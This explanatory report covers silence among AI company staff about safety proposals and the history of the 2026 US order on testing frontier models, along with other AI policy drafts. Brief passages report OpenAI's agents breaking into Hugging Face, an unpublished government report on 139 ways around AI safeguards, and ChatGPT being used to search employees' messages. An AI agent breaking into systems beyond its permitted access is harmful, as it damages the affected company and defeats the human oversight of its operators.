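Milliken and colleagues think the label "troublemaker" matters because of how coworkers respond to it. They start to read the person's questions as attacks, leave the person out of discussions, and cooperate less. The work then suffers, which seems to confirm the label. A researcher who imagines this may decide that one memo isn't worth the trouble, even in a company that never fires anyone for dissent.

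The 85% figure is uncertain. Even with a random sample of 40 people, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 71% to 93%, and these 40 were young MBA students who had volunteered to talk about speaking up. Staying silent once in an entire job was also enough to be counted. On the other hand, the researchers suspected that the students under-reported silence because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak their minds. The study is good at showing what staying silent feels like, but it can't be used to estimate how many good proposals a company loses.

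Of the 34 people who had held back, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also keeping quiet. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. A company that disciplines one researcher may therefore lose several proposals, including some from people who never met that researcher.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

People also stay silent in companies where the boss seems approachable and there are plenty of chances to speak. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) argued that employees carry taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Of their four studies, the first used interviews at a large company, the second used a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and the last two developed questionnaires to measure them. Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological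 safety* that she and Detert interviewed more than 230 people at a multinational high-tech company, across all levels, regions and functions. These employees had withheld ideas for improvement as well as bad news.

The two researchers settled on five beliefs:

- Managers feel they own current practices, so they take criticism of them personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
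- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up hurts your career.

The demand for solid data is especially awkward for cautious proposals about AI. A two-week wait, for example, might be meant to give people time to explain odd test results, but someone who believes in bringing proof first will stay silent until the results are explained.

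Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that once people acquire beliefs about speaking up, they stop deliberately testing them. An employee who stays silent gets no evidence that the boss would have welcomed the idea. Bachrach and Baratz's "misanticipated reactions" work the same way. People who hold back don't always feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, wrote that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

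Detert and Edmondson found that the beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for people's personalities, attitudes and working conditions. Knoll and colleagues then surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations and found that members of the same team or organisation tended to share the beliefs. Where the shared beliefs were stronger, people reported stronger motives for silence, beyond what the manager's openness and the general climate could explain. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the beliefs or the silence came first.

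These surveys also rely on self-report, and the same person often describes both the belief and the silence. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, found that employees' beliefs predicted their own reports of speaking up far better than they predicted their supervisors' reports. Perhaps people who think of themselves as cautious answer every question that way, or perhaps supervisors are poor judges because they can't notice an idea that nobody mentioned. Either way, studies that rely only on employees' answers probably overstate the link between these beliefs and silence.

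### The boss and the newspaper

None of the reasons in the table above is a fear of the press or the public. The study shows that people have plenty to fear besides publicity. It can't show that publicity never matters, because the interviewers asked about speaking to superiors and were unlikely to hear much about newspapers.

The case for secrecy depends partly on whom researchers fear. Keeping a draft memo inside the company removes the worry that a rival's lawyers or a hostile reporter will quote it. It doesn't help a researcher who is worried about the head of product, who will read the memo anyway. Confidentiality may even make things worse, since a manager who punishes the author of a confidential memo doesn't have to answer to anyone outside the company.

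NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. The researchers found that people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, but that this effect was weaker when their supervisor was open. Milliken and colleagues suggested letting staff give ideas to a designated person outside the normal hierarchy, who would present them for review. Companies can encourage supervisors to be open and appoint such a person without deciding whether drafts should ever become public.

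In practice the fears overlap. The lawyer in the imagined company dislikes the memo because of how it would look in court or in the press. The researcher sees only that the lawyer is annoyed, and learns to fear the lawyer. Stronger confidentiality might help indirectly here, by making the lawyer less worried about what staff put in writing.

Enforcing confidentiality can also make employees less candid. According to a February 2026 press report collected by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who could have seen leaked information. Employees who hear about this may leak less, but they may also hesitate to write a critical memo, or to open someone else's, because a record of having read it could later make them look suspicious.

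AIWI's collection also suggests that insiders worry most about their employers' reaction. It covers six people who gave their names and 16 cases in which staff spoke to journalists anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. The anonymous sources wanted their concerns in the news but did not want their employers to know who had raised them. All six named people had tried internal channels first. But AIWI chose these 22 cases from more than 70, and everyone in them eventually spoke, so the collection cannot include people who kept quiet because they feared publicity.

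### What AI company staff have told researchers

There is almost no good survey data on AI companies. The most relevant project is an anonymous questionnaire that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The five-minute questionnaire, which has an optional ten-minute extension, covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report but appears to have released no results or sample size by early December 2026.

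AIWI has had to recruit real employees without learning who they are. It uses recruitment routes that it considers verified and asks trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents can skip every question, including the one about their employer. AIWI promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but further down the page it lists metadata on how people complete the survey among its checks for fake responses. The two statements may refer to different things, but the apparent conflict might still lead a nervous employee to abandon the survey.

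The other evidence comes from interviews and campaigns:

- *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting systems. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."
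- Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* mentions anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they feared retaliation. That is hard to use without knowing how many people answered and how the surveys reached them.
- University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research, part of a doctoral project, in which engineers recognised ethical risks but workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.
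- Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered an earlier government-commissioned report, which found significant safety concerns among workers at leading companies.

These accounts agree with each other and with the older research on silence. The insider who expected subtle consequences, for example, had a concern similar to those of Milliken's interviewees. But an organisation campaigning for whistleblower protection will tend to meet people who have needed it, and a handful of such conversations can't be used to estimate what percentage of people hold back.

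O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* to find out whether the public debate about AI reflects researchers' opinions. They think it is the largest survey of its kind. The results don't measure silence at work, though, because someone can share strong opinions about AI's risks in a stranger's survey and still say nothing to a manager.

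The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked the companies instead for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of its safety ratings. All the firms that answered said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. One option in the questionnaire was pressure to "compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns", which comes close to describing a smothered proposal. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI tells staff to speak up about more than misconduct, including when "a decision or process raises concerns about safety", and promises to protect them from retaliation. On its face, that covers a researcher who objects to the rejection of the two-week wait.

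A written whistleblowing policy doesn't show whether staff use it. In late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI was the only major AI company to publish its policy, and that it had not committed to publishing figures on how many people used its channels or what happened to their reports. Counts of public scandals can't replace those figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) listed no new whistleblower or retaliation cases at OpenAI between its summer and November 2025 editions, which could mean that staff were content, the channels worked or people were too frightened to talk.

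No published survey of AI company staff appears to ask about draft proposals. A useful one would ask whether, in the past year, they had decided not to write down an idea for a safety measure and, if so, whose reaction worried them (their manager's, the lawyers', a customer's or the public's). Confidentiality could plausibly ease some of these worries but not others.

Such a survey would also need a high response rate, because fear affects who replies. Imagine a company of 1,000 people in which 300, or 30%, fear retaliation. If 10% of the frightened staff and 30% of the rest respond, only 12.5% of respondents will be afraid. If the frightened staff are more eager to share their concerns, and the two rates are reversed, the figure will be 56%.

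## The US order on testing frontier models, 2026

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on testing frontier models. Politico published the draft the next day, and on June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409. Outsiders can therefore compare the shelved draft with the adopted order, whereas surveys about withheld proposals can't show what became of a particular draft. People close to the events gave journalists conflicting explanations for why the first signing fell through.

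### The weeks before the cancelled signing

The order followed alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software security flaws that officials feared what attackers could do with one like it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had an outsized part in the response, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Leading companies had already agreed to pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials had to decide how much further to go.

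In early May the press reported that the administration was considering vetting new models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea with drug approval. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the US until a regulator approves it, so a similar rule for AI would have been far stricter than anything in the later draft. Politico's *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that the administration had floated compulsory review and then distanced itself from the idea within the month. No draft requiring such review has been made public.

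The White House began giving industry officials details of the order on the night of Tuesday, May 19. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but kept his influence, attended official briefings that week. Fortune (2026) reported that he had indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing.

People who wanted a stronger order also appealed to Trump. Days before the planned signing, his longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to him. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that they urged him to sign the order and also wanted more government oversight, while Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the letter as a request for mandatory testing, which the draft did not include.

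On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the following afternoon. The White House called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

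Politico published the full text of the draft in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026), timestamped 11:26 a.m. on Friday. Axios (2026) also published the draft that day, and Gizmodo printed a copy from a source who knew about the negotiations.

### The draft and the signed order compared

Most of the order concerned the government's own defences. It directed agencies to protect their networks against AI-assisted attacks, hire more security specialists and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 3 set out how frontier models would be tested.

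The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark to decide how strong a model's hacking abilities had to be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its unfinished model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for a limited time before anyone else outside the company got the model. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners", who would get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The developer could decline to take part.

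The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the signed text, keeps this design. The table sets it beside the leaked draft.

| Provision | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in designing the tests | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST |
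| Who decides which models count as covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | Unchanged |
| Time allowed for designing the framework | 60 days | Unchanged |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Unchanged |
| Mandatory licensing | The section authorises none | Unchanged, word for word |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury leads | Unchanged |
| Cyber defence of federal systems | 30-day deadlines for the main agencies | Unchanged |
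| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | A priority for the attorney general | Unchanged |

The remaining differences are copy-edits, such as spelling out "U.S." and correcting a paragraph number. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two versions nearly identical, while *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) called the signed one narrowed. Both descriptions are fair, because one number accounts for almost all of the narrowing.

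Both the draft and the signed order set a maximum window, so a company could have offered the government ten days under either. But officials tend to ask for the maximum, and the draft's 90 days is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and used the full window, the government would have had about six models under review at any time under the draft, but only about two under the signed order. The shorter window reduces the reviewers' workload and the delay for companies, but gives reviewers less time to find problems in each model.

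In both texts, the window ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, not to the public, so it also covers less than many news reports implied. If those partners then spent a few weeks fixing their systems, the public would wait longer than 30 days.

The ban on mandatory licensing was already in the leaked draft, which was voluntary throughout and stated that nothing in the section authorised a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Next Web got this wrong when it wrote that a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day one. If the government did give up compulsory review, it did so earlier in May, and that was probably a larger retreat than any between the leaked draft and the final order. The Miami Herald likewise noted that the signed order looked less aggressive than what people had been discussing publicly a few weeks before.

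The changes between the draft and the signed order clearly address only one of the reported objections, that review would slow down releases. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice, or that a later administration would make it compulsory, and the signed order adds no protection against either. A tech industry source had asked Axios why the Treasury would lead on security flaws when other agencies had more expertise, and the Treasury still leads.

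### Did leaks stop the signing?

Politico published the text a day after the cancellation, so only the earlier, partial leaks could have contributed to it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) notes that Axios had reported some of the order's contents earlier that week, and by early Thursday Politico's readers knew that the review would be voluntary and could last 90 days.

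These reports could have alerted an opponent whom the White House had not briefed. Journalists named three people who spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning: Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI and SpaceX. Sacks had been at the briefings. Meta was on the guest list, so Zuckerberg probably knew about the order without the press reports. Neither of Musk's companies is among the five that Frazier and Rozenshtein list as invited, so a leak might have mattered more in his case, although he could just as easily have heard about it from another executive.

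Trump may also have seen the order described as "regulation" in the coverage before his aides had explained how little it required. That would fit his reported dislike of regulation, but no published account describes it. Press reports may equally have helped the other side, since Bannon and his co-signatories were writing about an order the White House had not published.

Early disclosure is more likely to have affected the compulsory version. Industry and its allies had about two weeks to react to the first reports, compared with about two days for the later ones, and the administration retreated during those two weeks. But Hassett was speaking openly, which makes the episode look more like a trial balloon, or an official getting ahead of the policy, than a leak. The White House may also never have agreed on compulsory review, in which case there was no proposal for the publicity to stop.

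Trump signed the order, with a shorter window, after the whole draft had been public for eleven days. This is evidence against the view that early disclosure prevents a measure from being adopted. Publication may have helped the order, because anyone could check that the draft disclaimed licensing. On May 26, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein used the leaked text to argue that the order was about as modest as a federal response could be, but the reporting does not show that such arguments reached Trump.

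### The phone calls, the president and the guest list

Most accounts blame people who reached the president privately. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote an official who said that Sacks had called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had together persuaded the White House to call it off. Its sources said the three had been able to appeal to "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop faster, on the vice president's staff and at the National Economic Council. Hassett runs the Council, so if this is right, some of his officials opposed an idea he had recently defended in public.

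The accounts disagree on important details. Gizmodo, citing Politico, places the conversation between Sacks and Trump on Wednesday night, not Thursday morning, though they may have spoken twice. Musk denied the reports about his role, and Trump said the decision was his own. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond when Axios asked for comment on the calls.

Anonymous officials also had reasons to slant their accounts. The White House was divided, and those who had worked for the order would rather blame an outsider's phone call than admit that they had brought the president a text he disliked. Still, several news organisations independently reported that Sacks had objected and described his argument similarly.

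Showing the order to industry mattered less than it first appears. Sacks feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, a concern that did not depend on the order's wording and that he could have formed from newspaper reports. The White House also briefed companies that liked the plan. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Axios reported that tech companies broadly supported testing. The opponents differed from these supporters in that they could telephone the president.

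The secrecy of Sacks's objection probably did more damage. He reportedly signalled that he would not oppose the plan, then told Trump in private that he objected, when Bessent's allies weren't there to answer. If he had raised his worry in the briefings, an official could have pointed to the clause that ruled out licensing or offered a shorter window on the spot.

Any explanation must include Trump's own views. A source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was something "doomers" wanted. Trump told reporters he was concerned that it "could have been a blocker" in the race with China (The Washington Times, 2026). A general dislike of regulation probably didn't decide the matter, because he signed the same scheme less than two weeks later. Either the 60 days mattered a great deal to him, or something else changed his mind.

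Poor attendance may also explain the postponement. Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend at a day's notice and planned to send more junior people, which would have spoiled the photo opportunity. This fits the short notice and Trump's use of the word "postponed", but it doesn't explain why the government then cut the window by two thirds. Trump also eventually signed the order without a ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reported, so having the chief executives there can't have been essential. Their absence may only have made it easier to cancel the original signing.

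The explanation that best fits the evidence combines two of these. Trump was already wary of regulation, and people he trusted gave him an objection when nobody was there to rebut it. After twelve days and a modest concession on timing, he signed. Leaks are unlikely to explain the cancellation, but they might explain the earlier retreat from compulsory review. What changed Trump's mind remains unclear. Bessent's faction still wanted the order, Bannon's letter had shown that part of Trump's base wanted it to go further, and the shorter window let Trump say he had changed it.

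The White House played the order down once it was law. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) quotes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". The argument inside the administration continued. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in September that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, and a separate draft order for a self-regulatory body stalled.

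### A testing framework that only some companies saw

The signed order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They needed to settle practical matters that the order had left open, such as how the government would protect a company's model while testing it.

On August 3 an unnamed official said the deadline had been met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen them. The order classifies the benchmark for measuring hacking ability and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, which many policymakers had expected to read. The official replied that leaving documents unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

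Staff from several companies went through the framework at the White House the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune, and so did the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that the White House had not invited still did not know what the framework said.

Part of the text leaked within hours. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered only closed models, which developers do not release for anyone to download and run. A covered model also had to be "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but the framework defined neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log every use. Officials from several agencies would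 share the work. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, not early versions.

Open models were contentious. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of them, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. None of the reports claims that Huang won the exemption, though the timing might suggest it, and outsiders cannot compare the final framework with the draft that the three labs saw. A day after the exemption became public, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

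The framework was drafted on time, while the order it came from had run into trouble partly in public view. Trump had already approved the scheme by signing the order, so the framework did not face the same obstacle, and the difference should not be credited to secrecy. The framework's survival is also limited. Developers who have the text can complain if the government departs from it, but nobody else can tell whether the government follows it or notice if it becomes weaker.

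### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the document was being withheld for national security reasons and because it was still evolving. The Next Web explained the security argument, which is that a published review framework lets sophisticated adversaries learn what the government checks and what it doesn't.

That is a good reason to hide test questions, which the order had already classified, but a weaker one to hide who may apply, how long a review takes or how officials choose trusted partners. Chilson, who wanted less delay and had criticised the 90-day window, accepted that the benchmark might need to be secret but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works."

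The claim that the document was still evolving seems to conflict with the official's statement that it was complete. Forlini reported that companies were reviewing a "current draft" the day after that statement. Both claims may be true if the agencies had finished a version and expected to revise it, but in that case only the companies that attended could influence the revisions.

The strongest complaints concerned smaller companies and developers of open models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left them out of their talks. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, to the Center for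 American Progress, a liberal one. The signatories argued that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator. A large company can plan its launch around a month's review, but a small developer that doesn't know how the government defines "state-of-the-art" can't judge whether its next model will need one.

The coalition asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operating details, but accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. This at least partly answers The Next Web's criticism that the coalition had ignored the security argument.

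Members of Congress also objected. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision to block publication disappointing. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days.

By then the government was already controlling access to models by other means. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to go offline worldwide within ninety minutes. The government let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on both models on June 30. This account comes from *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework. The ban on mandatory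 licensing, much debated in May, limits only what Section 3 authorises, so it did not stop another part of the government from using an older power far more forcefully.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a group that works against authoritarianism in American government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies on August 7. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the government's name for the clearinghouse the order created. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks.

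The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that had helped draft the policy, answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy treated that as a refusal to hurry and sued on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to release what they could by September 30, with an index of anything they withheld.

Its main argument for speed was that the records would soon lose their value. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so by the end of an ordinary lawsuit the government would have reviewed several more under rules that outsiders couldn't read. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the law that the clearinghouse depended on, which protected companies that share information about cyber threats. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed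 reports on the attack within about six weeks, but they couldn't know whether the government's review tested for the same failure.

Protect Democracy supported its case with sworn statements from people the secrecy affected. One came from Tech Policy Press, a news site that had covered the order since June and said it could not report properly on the rules without seeing them (Protect Democracy, 2026).

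The first release came in mid-September, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the four defendants, produced 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages disclosed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government still refused to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of October 30, it withheld every record it had found, 30 in all, amounting to 60 pages. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it without revealing what is in it.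 Protect Democracy posted both documents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the entries:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (privileged advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

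The index shows more than the government may have intended. The earliest messages about trusted partners date from five weeks before the framework, so officials were already deciding who could use new models while they were still writing the rules. The government withheld the messages partly because, it said, the names came from confidential customer lists. That suggests the labs proposed at least some of the partners from among their own customers, which would favour companies that already did business with them.

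In August the official described the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the national security claim because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain some classified passages. In the second case, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it said in its letter that no part can be separated out.

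The Exemption 5 claim on the framework has a similar weakness, since the deliberative process privilege protects advice given before a decision and the White House had announced that the framework was finished. Showing the text to companies makes it even harder to present as an internal document. However, the government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, and a court may accept the national security claim without examining the others. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in early November, and there still appeared to be none in early December.

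The administration has meanwhile been more public about newer arrangements. On September 29 it unveiled another executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On December 3 officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The accord is not binding. The government announced it a month before refusing to release the testing framework.

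The draft order dated May 24 may be the most interesting record on the list. May 24 was a Sunday, three days after Trump cancelled the signing, so someone was apparently still working on the order that weekend. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises on whether executive orders are lawful. The draft is also the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse, although it predates the signed order by nine days.

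This draft might show when the 90-day window became 30, which the leaked and signed texts can't. If it already has the 30-day window, officials had a concession ready almost at once, and Trump or someone around him took another nine days to accept it. If it still has 90 days, the bargaining came later, and the lawyers' comments may show whether anyone had unreported doubts about the order.

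## Other government AI drafts that leaked, stalled or were withheld

The order on testing frontier models was a cautious draft, so its history can't show whether early disclosure harms cautious drafts in particular or any draft that would change the rules. Drafts that would loosen control of AI can help distinguish the two, because they should survive a leak largely unchanged if leaks damage only cautious drafts.

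Two drafts to loosen controls on AI leaked in November 2025, one from the White House and one from the European Commission. The table lists them alongside four drafts that would have tightened controls or disclosed more.

| Draft | What it would have done | Direction | Who saw it, and when | What changed | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on state AI laws | Sue states over their AI laws and withhold some federal money | Looser | Press and public, from November 19, 2025 | Gained exemptions; lost an attack on California's law | Signed December 11, 2025 |
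| EU digital omnibus | Postpone parts of the AI Act and relax data protection | Looser | Press and public, about two weeks before the official proposal | Lost a narrower definition of sensitive data | Provisional deal on the AI part, May 2026 |
| US self-regulatory body | Have an industry body vet leading models | Tighter than voluntary testing | Officials; press described the plan in July 2026 | Unclear | Reported stalled, August 2026 |
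| US red-teaming report | Publish 139 ways around AI safeguards | More disclosure | Authors and officials; public learned of it in August 2025 | Unclear | Still unpublished in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Require safety plans and incident reports | Tighter | Bill was public; a few insiders saw the governor's rewrite in December 2025 | Governor proposed text close to California's law | Takes effect January 2027 |
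| EU code of practice | Tell AI developers how to comply with the AI Act | Tighter | Everyone, in three published drafts | Discrimination left the list of compulsory risks | Published July 2025 |

### The US order against state AI laws

The six-page White House draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Under the draft, the attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary would deny some broadband money to states whose laws the administration disliked. Macias (2025), in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*, noted that the draft was labeled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", the language of the deliberative process privilege.

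The Information, Reuters and Semafor reported on a draft Trump executive order that would seek to preempt state AI laws before the newsletter Transformer published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) wrote that the administration might issue the order as early as Friday, November 21. That Friday, two sources said the White House had put it on hold, according to Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025).

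Law firms explained the pause in different ways. Morrison Foerster (2025) linked it to the press reports and to opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* said the White House was reportedly holding the order while Congress debated whether to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill. The second explanation fits the outcome better, because Trump signed the order soon after Congress rejected the provision. If hostile coverage had been the main obstacle, it is hard to see why it no longer stopped him by December 11.

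It is also unclear whether this was a leak. Tech Policy Press' *White House circulates draft executive order targeting state AI laws* described the administration as circulating the text, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that the White House had "floated" it after Trump publicly backed a ban on state rules. A draft order would have been a useful way to warn legislators that the president would act alone if they did not pass the ban themselves. A White House official told The Information only that talk of potential orders was speculation until the White House announced them.

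The official text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Setting it beside the leaked text in *Rumored Trump EO* brings out these differences:

| Subject | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Laws the task force may challenge | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| California's law on catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Attacked as "complex and burdensome" | Not named |
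| People who promote such laws | Accused of "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Not mentioned |
| Aims of a national framework | Few burdens on industry | Adds protecting children, copyright and communities, and preventing censorship |
| State laws that Congress should leave alone | None listed | Child safety, data centres, states' own purchase and use of AI, and others to be decided |
| Withholding broadband money | Included | Included |

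The person who posted the leaked text had used ChatGPT to convert it from a PDF and warned of possible errors, so small differences in wording may be conversion errors. Morrison Foerster and others confirm the most important change, the new exemptions.

Those exemptions apply only to the legislation that the president's advisers must draft for Congress, and the sections on lawsuits and funding have no such limits. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, still expected officials to honour the exemptions throughout. She argued that suing a state over a child-protection law would look terrible, and that the government has too few staff to challenge every state AI law. She thought broad AI laws like those of Colorado and California would be the most likely targets. Removing California's name therefore gave its law little protection, especially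 since the signed order still requires the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information.

The leak may not have produced the exemptions either. Pfefferkorn points out that some versions of an earlier proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws had already exempted child safety laws. Someone in the White House could have copied that idea without any pressure from the press. Populist conservatives had weeks to study the leaked draft but could not stop it. Axios reported that they pitched two alternative drafts to the White House in the final week and that both failed.

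Despite the order, states had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the year before, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026).

### The European omnibus

The European Commission's "digital omnibus" is a package of amendments to several EU laws. Drafts reached the press in early November 2025, and the Commission published its proposal on November 19, the same day the American draft became public.

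The proposal's most important change for AI would delay rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The AI Act's rules for most of these systems were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply once supporting technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

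Privacy campaigners objected most to the leaked changes to data protection. EU law gives extra protection to sensitive data, including information from which someone could infer a person's health or politics. The leaked draft would have limited that extra protection to data that revealed such things directly, making it easier to train AI on the rest. The official proposal did not change the definition. The Commission also seems to have shortened a grace period for labelling AI-generated content. Press accounts of the leaked draft said companies would have until August 2027, while the official text set a deadline of February 2027 for existing systems.

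The leak is a plausible cause, because the Commission conceded a point that the campaigners had attacked less than two weeks earlier. But Commission departments routinely comment on each other's drafts before publication, and officials responsible for data protection had their own reasons to dislike the change. An outsider can't tell from the two versions which objection worked.

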